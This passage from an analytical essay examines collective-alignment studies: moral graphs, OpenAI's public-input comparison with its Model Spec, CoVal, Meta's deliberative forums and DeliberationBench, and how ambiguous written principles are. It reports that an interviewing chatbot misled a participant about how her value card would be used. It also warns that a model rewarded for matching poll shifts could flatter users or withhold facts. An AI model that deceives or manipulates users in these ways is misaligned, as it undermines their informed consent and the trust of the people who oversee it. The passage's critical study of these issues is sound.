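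- Discipline: t
- Curiosity: t + 0.85 × t = 1.85t
- Confidence: t + 0.85 × 1.85t = 2.57t

The scores must add up to 1, so t is about 0.18. Discipline gets 18%, Curiosity 34% and Confidence 47%. Confidence scores highest because the support that Curiosity received passes on to it.

This inheritance makes the ranking sensitive to a few votes. If 60% of the public would call the second step a gain, a new group of 15 people would still lack a majority for it about 21% of the time. Without that link, Curiosity would lead with 48%, and Confidence would drop from first to joint last, with 26%. Fifteen votes per link is realistic. If all 500 participants judged three stories, they made 1,500 judgments, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 links.

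The real ranking also changed as people joined. Women who said they had had or considered an abortion produced the card "Informed Autonomy" more often than any other. Its PageRank position rose as more judgments came in, while its position by number of votes slipped slightly. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the method brings out expertise as more people take part. But it also means a smaller panel would have ranked the card lower. With only one card from one question, we can't tell whether the ranking was settling or would have kept changing.

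### Agreement and robustness

When participants saw their card beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% said their card's position was fair. An appendix says the same 89% endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim, because participants could think the position was fair and still prefer their own value.

Klingefjord and colleagues also report that values converged across the political spectrum, even on abortion, but they give no figures by party. The rule for creating links doesn't guarantee such agreement, because a link could pass by eight votes to seven with all eight from the same party. Polis's group-aware consensus, by contrast, would give a very low score to a statement that one opinion group rejected.

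"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" calls a training target robust if a well-resourced outsider would find it hard to influence. The researchers left bribery, hacking and other deliberate attacks for later work and concentrated on ideology. They had a language model rate how ideological each participant's first message was. They found no correlation between this rating and participants' answers when asked whether the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

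People who began with slogans therefore seem to have been about as satisfied as everyone else. But nobody tried to influence the participants, so the test doesn't show whether a campaign could have changed their cards. Nobody interviewed the same people twice, either, so the central claim that reasons are steadier than preferences remains untested. Researchers could test both by showing a political advertisement to a random half of the participants before the interview, then interviewing everyone again a month later.

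Another test examined whether cards carry over from one question to another. Participants picked out the cards they thought wise for their chosen question, and they approved cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). People's values may be stable across situations, or the cards may be general enough to fit almost anything, which would count against the claim that they are more specific than constitutional principles. The software had also chosen cards that resembled each participant's own, so they may have been easy to approve whichever question they were written for.

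Klingefjord and colleagues reran the voting stage of Anthropic's public input exercise with 300 Americans, using the same question and seed statements from the original. This is the closest thing to a second panel for that exercise. They used it to compare how participants felt about that method and the moral graph, and the moral graph did better on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy. They didn't report whether the new panel supported the same statements as the first, but they published the voting results, so someone could check.

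### The interviewer and the word "wiser"

One published interview shows how much the chatbot can affect a card. A Christian woman first said that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own decisions, she said she had once been frightened because she thought she was pregnant, and had later changed her mind about abortion. The chatbot then wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

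She objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists in faiths she considered false. The chatbot replied that the card would guide ChatGPT only in its conversations with her, and she accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians". This reply was misleading because the study was building one graph for everyone, and the card she had seen contained no such condition.

The card also left out her original view that the girl should not have the abortion. The researchers regard statements like this as ideology that hides a more personal value, and her story gives some support to this. But such a view can also be a considered moral conviction, and the cards have no place for it because they list only what to pay attention to. Part of the agreement on abortion may therefore come from leaving out the conclusions people disagree about. The same program also interviewed all 500 people,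 so a slant in its questions would make their cards look more alike, just as a shared facilitator's slant would.

The stories may have steered people too. GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants could answer only yes, no or not sure. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by writing equally persuasive stories in both directions and showing each to a random half of participants. If 75% approved of moving from discipline to curiosity and 70% approved of the reverse, most of the approval would be due to the storytelling.

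They describe the graph as coherent because it contained only one small cycle, in which following the links to wiser values leads back to the starting card. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if GPT-4 usually proposed the same direction for a given pair of values, cycles would be rare even if participants approved every story they read.

The definition of "wiser" also favours values that balance several concerns. Someone who thinks one consideration should override all others may see balancing as a loss of principle. When the researchers found no value that could reconcile a conflict, which happened about 4% of the time, they left the comparison out of the graph.

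### Comparing the public with OpenAI's Model Spec

For *Collective alignment*, its August 2025 study, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, from 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person considered between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people could reasonably disagree about the best response. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

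Participants never read the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the document to a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers according to the document. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

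The 80% figure depends partly on which model did the ranking. The Model Spec is open to interpretation, and OpenAI acknowledges that another model might apply it differently. OpenAI also says the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its judgments, so some of its agreement with the public may come from that training. OpenAI could estimate this effect by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would provide little evidence about the Model Spec.

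OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model looked for patterns, suggested changes to the document and tested whether they brought the ranker closer to the public. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed a nuance about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method missed. The automated method produced much the same proposals whether it read conversations in large batches or one at a time, which is modest evidence of stability across procedures. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure participants would have recognised the proposals as their own.

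### Which proposals OpenAI accepted

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the study by an AI consultancy, lists the main decisions, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account:

| Proposal | Decision in August 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
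| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more work |

Many participants had favoured tailored political content, and a large share had supported erotica. The adopted proposal kept the existing ban on manipulating individuals or groups by exploiting their characteristics.

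OpenAI's staff made these decisions through internal review. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. In 2025, the reviewers also considered safety policy and planned products, and they were less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority. The refusal on political content fits the October 2025 Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) promises not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

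Internal review can make a training target more stable by making it less dependent on the public. If 80% of a second panel had supported tailored political messages, instead of 60%, OpenAI would probably still have refused, because it objected to the consequences of such messages at scale. Instability in the public's answers matters most for proposals the company is willing to accept.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not treating the survey as final. A participant sees one tailored message as a useful piece of writing, and the task doesn't prompt them to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different version to each of ten million voters. People also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or users' emotional dependence. Briefings and discussion could have raised these points. In Texas, customers stopped putting renewable energy first after learning about its limits,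 but the survey can't show whether its participants would have changed their minds similarly.

### Scoring answers with the public's criteria

The same participants supplied the data for *CoVal*. After ranking the answers to a request, they rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10 and could add and rate their own. Hitzig and colleagues then used language models to remove unclear or irrelevant entries, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

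Participants ranked the answers before giving their criteria, so some criteria may be justifications for a choice they had already made. Asking a random half of participants for their criteria before showing them any answers could have tested this.

Participants never saw each other's criteria, so each written-in criterion was rated only by the person who wrote it. A request had about 15 criteria on average, of which at most six were ready-made, so around nine came from one person each. Suppose 16 people give six ready-made criteria an average of +4, and nine participants each add a criterion and rate it +9. Under the scoring rule described earlier, each ready-made criterion has a weight of 4 × 2, or 8, and each written-in one has a weight of 9. The written-in criteria then account for 81 of the 129 points, or 63%, even though only one person rated each of them. A new panel would write different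 criteria, though many would probably express similar ideas.

Positively rated criteria can also conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one such criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues produced a shorter list for each request, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. The shorter list for this request included a neutral, culturally sensitive tone but not the Islamic context. The researchers write that there may be "no single stable target to predict" on questions that divide people.

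To test whether the criteria could predict new rankings, the researchers recruited 297 new participants from 31 countries and brought back 685 of the original ones. For each of 140 requests, they took the answer that the first panel had liked best and had a language model rewrite it in two ways, once to meet more of the criteria and once to be generally clearer and more helpful. Participants ranked all three versions.

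Both returning and new participants preferred the version with the higher score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The criteria predicted newcomers' choices about as well as those of the people who had written them, in one of the few direct tests of whether one panel's results carry over to another. Agreement with the scores rose to about 75% of pairs when the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each request, because averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. The full and shorter lists gave the same order for about 90% of pairs, so dropping most of the criteria made little difference to these rankings.

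A 60% success rate is better than it sounds, because people's own inconsistency limits how high it can go. When ten people in the small study repeated comparisons of chatbot answers, they made the same choice 68% of the time. If everyone picks their usual favourite with probability 0.8, they will repeat their choice 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time, and even a perfect prediction of their favourites will be right only 80% of the time. The study's requests and people were different from CoVal's, so this is only a rough guide to what CoVal could have achieved.

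On the answers from the original survey, the scores matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs, even though participants had written their criteria after reading those answers. The Model Spec Ranker agreed with people about 80% of the time in the same survey. The two figures may count agreement differently, but they don't support the idea that a list of stated reasons captures people's preferences better than a model applying OpenAI's document. As in the kidney studies, the reasons people give predict their choices imperfectly.

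Hitzig and colleagues showed the 685 returning participants requests they had seen before, but had them rank new answers. If the participants had also rated the old criteria and ranked the old answers again, the researchers could have directly tested whether reasons last longer than preferences by comparing how often people changed their ratings and their rankings.

### Revising a specification after seeing the choices behind it

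A small study gives some evidence of how people's reasons and verdicts change when they think longer. In *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five computer science graduate students rank CoVal's four answers to one difficult request, then write a specification for how a chatbot should handle it. Each specification contained an ideal answer and the factors that the chatbot had to get right.

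They then spent about 35 minutes exploring a tree of the decisions that lead to different answers. The tree might ask what the user is trying to achieve, whether helping would cause harm, and if so whether the chatbot should refuse, explain the problem or find a safer way to help. Trees of this kind had 173 decisions and 394 answers on average. Afterwards, the students could revise their specifications:

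| Request | Change to the ideal answer | Change to the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the popularity of skin-whitening products | Begin with historical and commercial context instead of harm | None |
| Polish an essay praising colonisation | None: still refuse | Added one about harmful uses |
| Write a blog title claiming that cow urine conquers cancer | None: still warn about the evidence | Added three |
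| Say whether homosexuality is a sin | Added a neutral overview as a second ideal answer | Added two |
| Explain how to cheat in an exam | Still refuse, but offer help with doing well honestly | Added the offer of help as a secondary aim |

If reasons were steadier than preferences, the ideal answers should have changed more often than the factors. Only the student with the skin-whitening request fitted that pattern. The other four changed their factors, and three kept their basic verdict. But adding a factor is a smaller change than reversing one, and nobody abandoned a factor they had started with. The students' reasons seem to have been more incomplete than unstable, which would be a problem for any developer who trains on the first reasons people give.

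The student with the colonisation essay changed position twice. The student first thought polishing it was acceptable because it was a class exercise, then realised that anyone could use that excuse. Comparing only the first and last specifications would miss both changes. Confidence rose for three students and fell for two, one of whom explained that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident".

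The study doesn't show how often the public would make such revisions, because it had only five students, all chosen because they were likely to have views on AI alignment already. All five ranked the answers before exploring the tree, so some of the additions may simply reflect another half-hour of thought. A language model, guided by one alignment researcher, wrote the trees of decisions that the students chose from, and organised them around the tension between giving users what they ask for and preventing harm. A tree built around fairness or religious duty might have led the same students to add different factors.

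## Deliberated opinion as a standard for chatbots: Meta's Community Forum and DeliberationBench

Unlike the people who ranked answers for OpenAI or wrote cards for the moral graph, participants in Meta's Community Forums discussed the questions with each other. Meta, the company behind Facebook and the Llama language models, held these deliberative polls about chatbots in four countries in October 2023, working with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and the Stanford laboratory that Fishkin leads. Four separate panels went through the same process on the same weekend. Other researchers have since used the American panel's answers as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people.

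### Four panels, one agenda

In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report that the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people who had signed up to its survey panels. Of these, 1,545 took part in the deliberation: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Meta chose the countries. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without deliberating.

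The small groups met by video, and a computer program moderated them, managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet members and moving the discussion through an agenda of 38 proposals. These are the percentages in favour of seven of them, before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
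| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Personalise answers using the user's online activity | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
| Design chatbots to be human-like | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| Train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let informed users use chatbots any way they like, including romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
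| Let users interact any way they like within the law, informed or not | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |

The four panels mostly agreed. Participants rated 36 proposals from 0 to 10, and for 28 of them, either all four panels had a majority in favour after the weekend or none did. Before the weekend, this was true of 24. Part of the increase probably comes from people who first answered "don't know" and later took a side, which makes a majority easier to reach.

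The widest disagreement in the table is about using people's online activity, which 65% of Brazilians and 32% of Germans supported after deliberating. Discussion barely changed this gap. Brazilians and Germans may simply want different things, so the gap doesn't mean that either result is unstable. But a developer who averaged the two results would get a rule that suits neither country.

### Did the panels move in the same direction?

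To separate the effect of deliberation from other causes, Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change. This left significant shifts on 7 of the 36 proposals in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the United States. We would expect about two in each country by chance, and four or more about 10% of the time if the proposals were independent. The American panel therefore provides little evidence that deliberation changed more than a few answers.

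After this subtraction, all four panels had moved in the same direction on 10 of the 36 proposals, compared with the four or five expected by chance. The shifts were less consistent than in the Texas utility polls, where three panels moved in the same direction on eight of ten scales. This is unsurprising because the Texas panels came from one state, while Meta's came from four countries and used four languages. Also, when deliberation barely changes opinion on a proposal, the direction of the measured shift is mostly noise.

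Two results did recur in every panel. Support fell for chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user, and it rose for using past conversations if the user knows and can delete them. Both shifts were significant everywhere except Germany. The German comparison is also the weakest, because participants and controls already differed on 13 proposals before the weekend.

Panels can also move in opposite directions and end up closer together. One proposal was that chatbots should present the perspectives of international organisations even where these conflict with local ones. Support fell from 70% to 62% in Brazil and rose from 47% to 55% in Spain, which reduced the gap from 23 points to 7. For a developer who needs a training target, the panels' final positions matter more than the direction in which they moved.

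### Contradictions that survived the weekend

The last three rows of the table are hard to reconcile. In Brazil, 78% wanted chatbots trained to avoid romance and 64% wanted users to be free to interact in any way within the law. Those figures add up to 142%, so at least 42% of the panel must have supported both. The minimum overlap is about 25% in Germany, 24% in Spain and 15% in the United States.

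Some of these people may have meant that users are free to try and chatbots should decline. But in Brazil, support for letting users do as they like was 26 points lower when the proposal mentioned romance, even though that version also required the user to be informed, which should have made it more acceptable. This looks like a framing effect that a weekend of deliberation did not remove. A developer who trained on this panel's answers to the general proposal would get a more permissive chatbot than one who trained on the same panel's answers to the specific proposal.

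### The same question two years later

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024 on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The 887 participants came from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants preferred to choose actively what an agent remembers, and found AI help with personal relationships more acceptable when the other person knew about it. The 2023 panels had held similar views on both subjects.

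Opinions about human-like AI are harder to compare. The Stanford laboratory's announcement, *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, lists support for human-like agents among the main findings. In 2023, only Spain had a majority for human-like chatbots, although all four panels supported making chatbots as human-like as possible if the user was informed. The countries, the technology and the questions had all changed by 2024, so we can't tell from these results whether opinion had changed too.

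The convener can also influence how readers interpret a result after the deliberation ends. Meta writes in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the public in these regions broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", provided there are transparency and user controls. Stanford's summary begins with transparency, consent and privacy. The two accounts are compatible, but they would suggest different priorities to someone writing a constitution.

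One question allows a direct comparison within a country. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, combining three questions about everyday life, work and personal life:

| American panel | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| November 2025 | 38.2% | 47.2% |

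Deliberation made both panels more positive, but the 2025 panel was still less positive after deliberating than the 2023 panel had been before it started. With panels of about 400 and 300 people, the standard error of the difference is nearly 4 points. The 12-point fall between the panels' pre-deliberation results is therefore very unlikely to be chance, while the 7-point fall between their post-deliberation results is borderline. A developer still relying on the 2023 result in 2025 would have been citing a majority that had probably disappeared.

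This question concerns a general attitude, and people can lose enthusiasm for AI while keeping the same views on how it should behave. Putting the 2023 proposals to a new American panel would be a better test.

The 2025 forum also tested whether framing affected opinions. Its 319 American participants rated proposals about glasses with built-in AI, first for the present and then for a future ten years away in which such glasses are common. After deliberation, 86% wanted the glasses to record only on the wearer's instruction in the present version, and 83% wanted this in the future version. Support for glasses that choose what to record but ask permission first was 46% for the present and 41% for the future. Stanford's researchers found no significant effect of the rewording. However, the test was easy to pass because the same people rated both versions and could try to be consistent. Giving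 each version to a random half of the panel would be a harder test.

### Do chatbots change opinions as deliberation does?

Hewitt and colleagues instead used deliberated opinion to evaluate how chatbots affect what people think. Developers need a way to distinguish helpful influence from manipulation without first agreeing on which opinions are correct. The researchers' benchmark, DeliberationBench, compares opinion changes in conversations with chatbots with those in deliberative polls.

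DeliberationBench used 65 proposals from four American polls. Thirty-six came from Meta's 2023 forum, and the others came from America in One Room and two later polls on climate and democratic reform. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person a topic and one of six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The control group talked to it about travel instead. Everyone rated the relevant proposals before and after the conversation. The models received almost no special instructions, because the aim was to measure their ordinary influence.

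The proposals that gained the most support in the polls also tended to gain the most in the chats. This association was significant for both the chatbot questions and the political ones. It was absent in the control group, so rating the proposals twice or simply using a chatbot can't explain it. The six models had similar effects.

The benchmark is much less informative about any single proposal. The American panel in Meta's forum moved significantly more than its controls on only four proposals, so for most of the others we don't know which way deliberation moves Americans. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this noise weakens the correlation, so the true resemblance may be stronger than it appears. But if a chatbot moves people in the opposite direction from the poll on one question, the poll result may be wrong.

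The standard also depends on the country. A chatbot that made people more favourable to the perspectives of international organisations would agree with the Spanish panel but contradict the Brazilian one. Hewitt and colleagues used only American data and limit their conclusions to Americans.

### The partisan gap

The average difference between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale in the polls. In the chats it widened by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but a planned one had a similar result. Opinions became less spread out in the polls and slightly more spread out after the chats, although the change after the chats was not significantly different from the control group's.

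Average opinion can move by the same amount whether or not the parties converge. Suppose equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a proposal, with Democrats at 8 and Republicans at 4. If deliberation moves them to 8.2 and 4.8, the average rises by 0.5 and the gap shrinks from 4 to 3.4. If chats move them to 8.5 and 4.5, the average also rises by 0.5, but the gap remains 4. A developer who checked only the average would think the chats had the same effect as the deliberation.

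Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, whereas political opponents don't, but they can't confirm this with their data. Length may also matter, since ten minutes of typing is much shorter than a weekend of deliberation. A longer conversation with a model that argued for the other side would help separate the two explanations.

### Why matching the polls should not be the goal

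Hewitt and colleagues advise against using this benchmark as a training target by rewarding a model when its users' opinions move as the panel's did. Their case for deliberative polls rests on how participants change their minds, and a matching shift doesn't show that a chatbot's users changed theirs in the same way. A model trained to produce a half-point rise in support could learn to score well by flattering users or leaving out inconvenient facts.

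A chatbot might also do better than the panel. If it tells users something important that the briefing left out, their opinions may move the other way, and training would penalize the chatbot for that. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, especially those that benefit the model's developer. For example, all four of Meta's panels became more wary of chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user, so if a company's chatbot made people less wary of this, the reason would be worth investigating.

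### How deliberated results age

The benchmark needs recent polls even as a monitoring tool. Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on immigration and several other issues because the relevant information had changed since people deliberated. They expect many of the remaining questions to need new polls soon, and think the problem may be especially severe for questions about AI. Meta's 2023 panels discussed chatbots that mainly produced text, and within a year the organisers were asking about agents that act for their users.

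Leaving out questions on which the facts have changed does not remove every result that may be out of date. The benchmark still includes proposals on taxes and benefits from the 2019 Dallas poll, including the savings bond for newborns. By the following July, participants' opinions on economic policy had mostly returned to where they started. A chatbot that doesn't move people on these questions as the Dallas poll did is departing from views that many of the original participants no longer held. Fishkin's defence, that a poll records what people think when the arguments are fresh, applies here too. It suits a benchmark for influence better than a rule for behaviour, because the benchmark depends on how good arguments affect people's opinions, and that effect may change more slowly than the opinions themselves.

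### Can a fair process justify an answer that might have been different?

Variation between panels or years looks like a defect if the aim is to measure opinion. But Huang and colleagues drew on Iason Gabriel's argument for choosing principles by a fair procedure. If fairness justifies the result, the fact that another panel would have chosen differently counts against it no more than the fact that another jury might have acquitted counts against a conviction.

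I think this argument covers some kinds of instability and not others. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance of a place is fair, although real lotteries choose only among volunteers, which weakens the point. But if mentioning romance changes support by 26 points, whoever writes the proposals has an influence that no participant has. An unstable result can therefore be legitimate if the instability comes from chance, but it is much less legitimate if it comes from the choices of a company with a stake in the result.

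This is one reason to want a convener without a stake in the answer. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Their subject is how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters who stay together catch a stag, but each will settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave. Companies and governments could all gain from a slower pace, but only if each trusts the others to keep to it. That trust requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Evaluators can't be that witness if the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply.

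When everyone needs to follow the same rule, such as a speed limit, the exact rule matters less than everyone's acceptance of it. Two assemblies might choose somewhat different limits, and either could be far better than none. This reasoning applies less well to a chatbot's values. Companies don't all need the same rule on romantic conversations, so a developer can't defend an arbitrary rule by saying that everybody had to settle on something.

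### The objection that there is no collective will to find

Revel and Pénigaud, who deny that a group has a will independent of the procedure used to find it, object to a different step. They call a deliberative poll's result hypothetical because it concerns what a better-informed public would think about options that somebody else selected, rather than a decision the public has made. They worry that people will come to rely on such results and mistake a useful description of public opinion for an instruction.

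They still think some pictures of the public are better than others. A "reasonable representation" of the public, in their terms, must respond to real changes in what people want, help citizens understand themselves as a group, and remain open to correction. The first condition comes close to requiring stability, because a result that changes with the moderator or the order of the questions is responding to something other than people's preferences. That gives critics of the idea of a collective will as much reason as its defenders to repeat an exercise with a second panel.

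In an election, voters know the result is binding, everyone entitled to vote can take part, and the losers can organise for the next one. Meta's forum had none of these features, which weakens the defence that a fair process can settle a question, as elections do, without discovering a pre-existing will. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes public feedback as a complement to what the company hears from experts and others. That is close to the advisory role Revel and Pénigaud recommend, but it leaves the decision, and the responsibility for it, with Meta.

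Another reply is to give assemblies tasks that depend less on one exact answer. *What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance for officials who may have to act quickly in an emergency, or judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Two panels might agree that a company had violated its own constitution even if they would have written different constitutions themselves.

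### Regular renewal

The most practical reply is to treat every result as temporary. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, written a month before her article with Tang, Landemore accepts that a global constitution for AI based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She answers that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. She proposes a quick consultation through chatbots, then online deliberation between people, then national assemblies and a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. She also asks Meta to turn its forums into a standing institution.

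The historical comparison supports renewal, but it also shows how slow correction can be. The United States adopted its constitution in the 1780s and guaranteed women the vote in 1920. Correction is more likely when it is scheduled. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes one way to schedule it, a council of 100 representative Americans serving two-year terms. After three months of training, they would select three constitutions from a pool of candidates instead of drafting their own.

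Rules with narrow support need checking sooner than rules with broad support. The share of deliberating Americans who saw AI's impact as positive fell by about 3.6 points a year. If support for a rule fell at that rate, a 55% majority would last less than 18 months and an 80% majority more than eight years. The rate comes from one question asked twice, so it is weak evidence for a timetable.

Frequent renewal also adds random variation. By the earlier calculation, two panels of 100 would disagree roughly a third of the time about a rule with 55% support, even if public opinion did not change. A developer who followed each new panel would keep reversing the model's behaviour for no good reason. One remedy is to keep the existing rule unless a new panel rejects it by a clear margin. But this gives a lasting advantage to whichever side happened to win the first time, so the first panel should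 be as large as the developer can afford.

Chatbots may also influence the people who are asked to renew their rules. Hewitt and colleagues found that 44% of the people who discussed chatbot policy with a chatbot said the conversation had changed their views. Members of a renewal panel may have spent years talking to models trained on the previous panel's answers. If they endorse the existing rules, it may be because the rules have worked well or because the models have persuaded them. Stanford already offers participants a chatbot that answers questions about the briefing, and 57% of the Americans in the 2025 wearables forum used it. A convener could begin to measure this influence by offering such a chatbot to a random half of the panel and comparing the two halves' answers, though this would detect only the effect of the last few days, not of the years before.

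## From agreed principles to model behaviour

Even a rule that every panel supports year after year can lead to unpredictable behaviour, because someone has to apply it to cases the panels never discussed. Suppose two panels agree unanimously that a chatbot should respect people's privacy. A user then asks for help finding the address of a school friend they have lost touch with. Some people who voted for the rule would think it forbids helping, and others would disagree. In Constitutional AI, a language model settles such questions during training without being able to consult the panels.

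### Measuring disagreement over cases

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* proposes a score called DELTA for how ambiguous a rule is. Raters read the rule and a series of cases, and for each case they say whether the rule permits it and whether the rule prohibits it. The two answers need not be opposites. For example, if students may not use AI for homework, a student who uses it to quiz herself hasn't broken the rule, but a rater may hesitate to say that the rule permits this. A clear "permitted" counts as 1, a clear "prohibited" as 0 and any other combination as 0.5.

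If x is the average across raters, the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x). The chance that two random raters reach opposite verdicts is 2x(1 − x), which is never more than 0.5, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. The rule's score is the average over all the cases. For a rule with three cases:

- x = 0.9 gives 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36
- x = 0.5 gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1
- x = 0.7 gives 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84

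The average is 2.2 / 3, or about 0.73. This score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other rules that the same kind of raters have applied to the same cases.

A case can score 1 because half the raters are sure it is permitted and half are sure it is not, or because nobody can tell. Splitting the formula would separate these possibilities and help a convener. If members are sure but disagree, their vote concealed a real dispute, but if nobody can tell, the rule probably needs better wording.

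Because human raters are expensive, the researchers also used a language model to simulate them. They compared its scores with those of real people on 20 university speech policies, ranging from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a version of the legal test for incitement. Thirty Americans, balanced by party, applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48. This correlation is moderate and comes from a single topic, so simulated raters could help a convener find rules worth checking with people but couldn't replace that check.

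### Do vague statements win more support?

The researchers expected vaguer statements to attract broader support, because people who want different things can each read their own preference into them. If so, a consensus cut-off would tend to select the principles that give a model the least guidance.

In four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, vaguer statements got no more support from the less favourable of the two opinion groups. In data from the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements from people's written opinions, vaguer statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings, more lukewarm or neutral ones, and about as much disagreement.

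This suggests that a convener can ask for specific statements without losing much agreement. But the ambiguity scores came from simulated raters that nobody had checked against human raters on these subjects, and a noisy measure can hide a real relationship. If the simulated scores were again correlated at 0.48 with human ones, a true correlation of 0.3 between vagueness and support would appear as only about 0.14. None of the statements concerned AI, and participants may have firmer ideas about what a taxi regulation would mean in practice than about what an honest chatbot would do.

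### Models reading the same rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that principles from Anthropic and CIP's public exercise that ask for the "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable" answer give no clear guidance. Its experiments used Anthropic's own constitution instead, with 56 principles rewritten as rules that an answer either meets or breaks. Five open models then judged answers from real chatbot conversations against these rules. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. On two of those rules, one about equal rights and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of conversations.

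Only one of the five models has to dissent to break unanimity. If each model departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, independently of the others, all five would agree only about half the time. But for at least one to dissent 85% of the time, each would have to depart from the usual verdict about a third of the time. Some of this disagreement may be about whether a rule applies, since it is hard to say whether a pasta recipe shows a desire for humanity's benefit.

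He and colleagues tested two remedies borrowed from law. One was to tell every model how to read the rules, for instance narrowly or broadly. This usually increased agreement between models on the five most disputed rules, although the most effective instruction varied by rule. Without an instruction, all five models tended to read the rules broadly. Whether to read a rule about harm narrowly or broadly is partly a question of values, so a convener could ask the panel to decide.

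The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A program proposes new wordings and keeps the one that produces the least disagreement. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which here runs from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split). These are three of the five rules they rewrote, in shortened form:

| Original | Rewritten | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
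| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |

With 12 interpreters, a score of 0.41 is what we would see if one interpreter disagreed with the rest in every conversation. All 12 were the same model given different reading instructions, so the results don't show whether different models would agree on the new wording.

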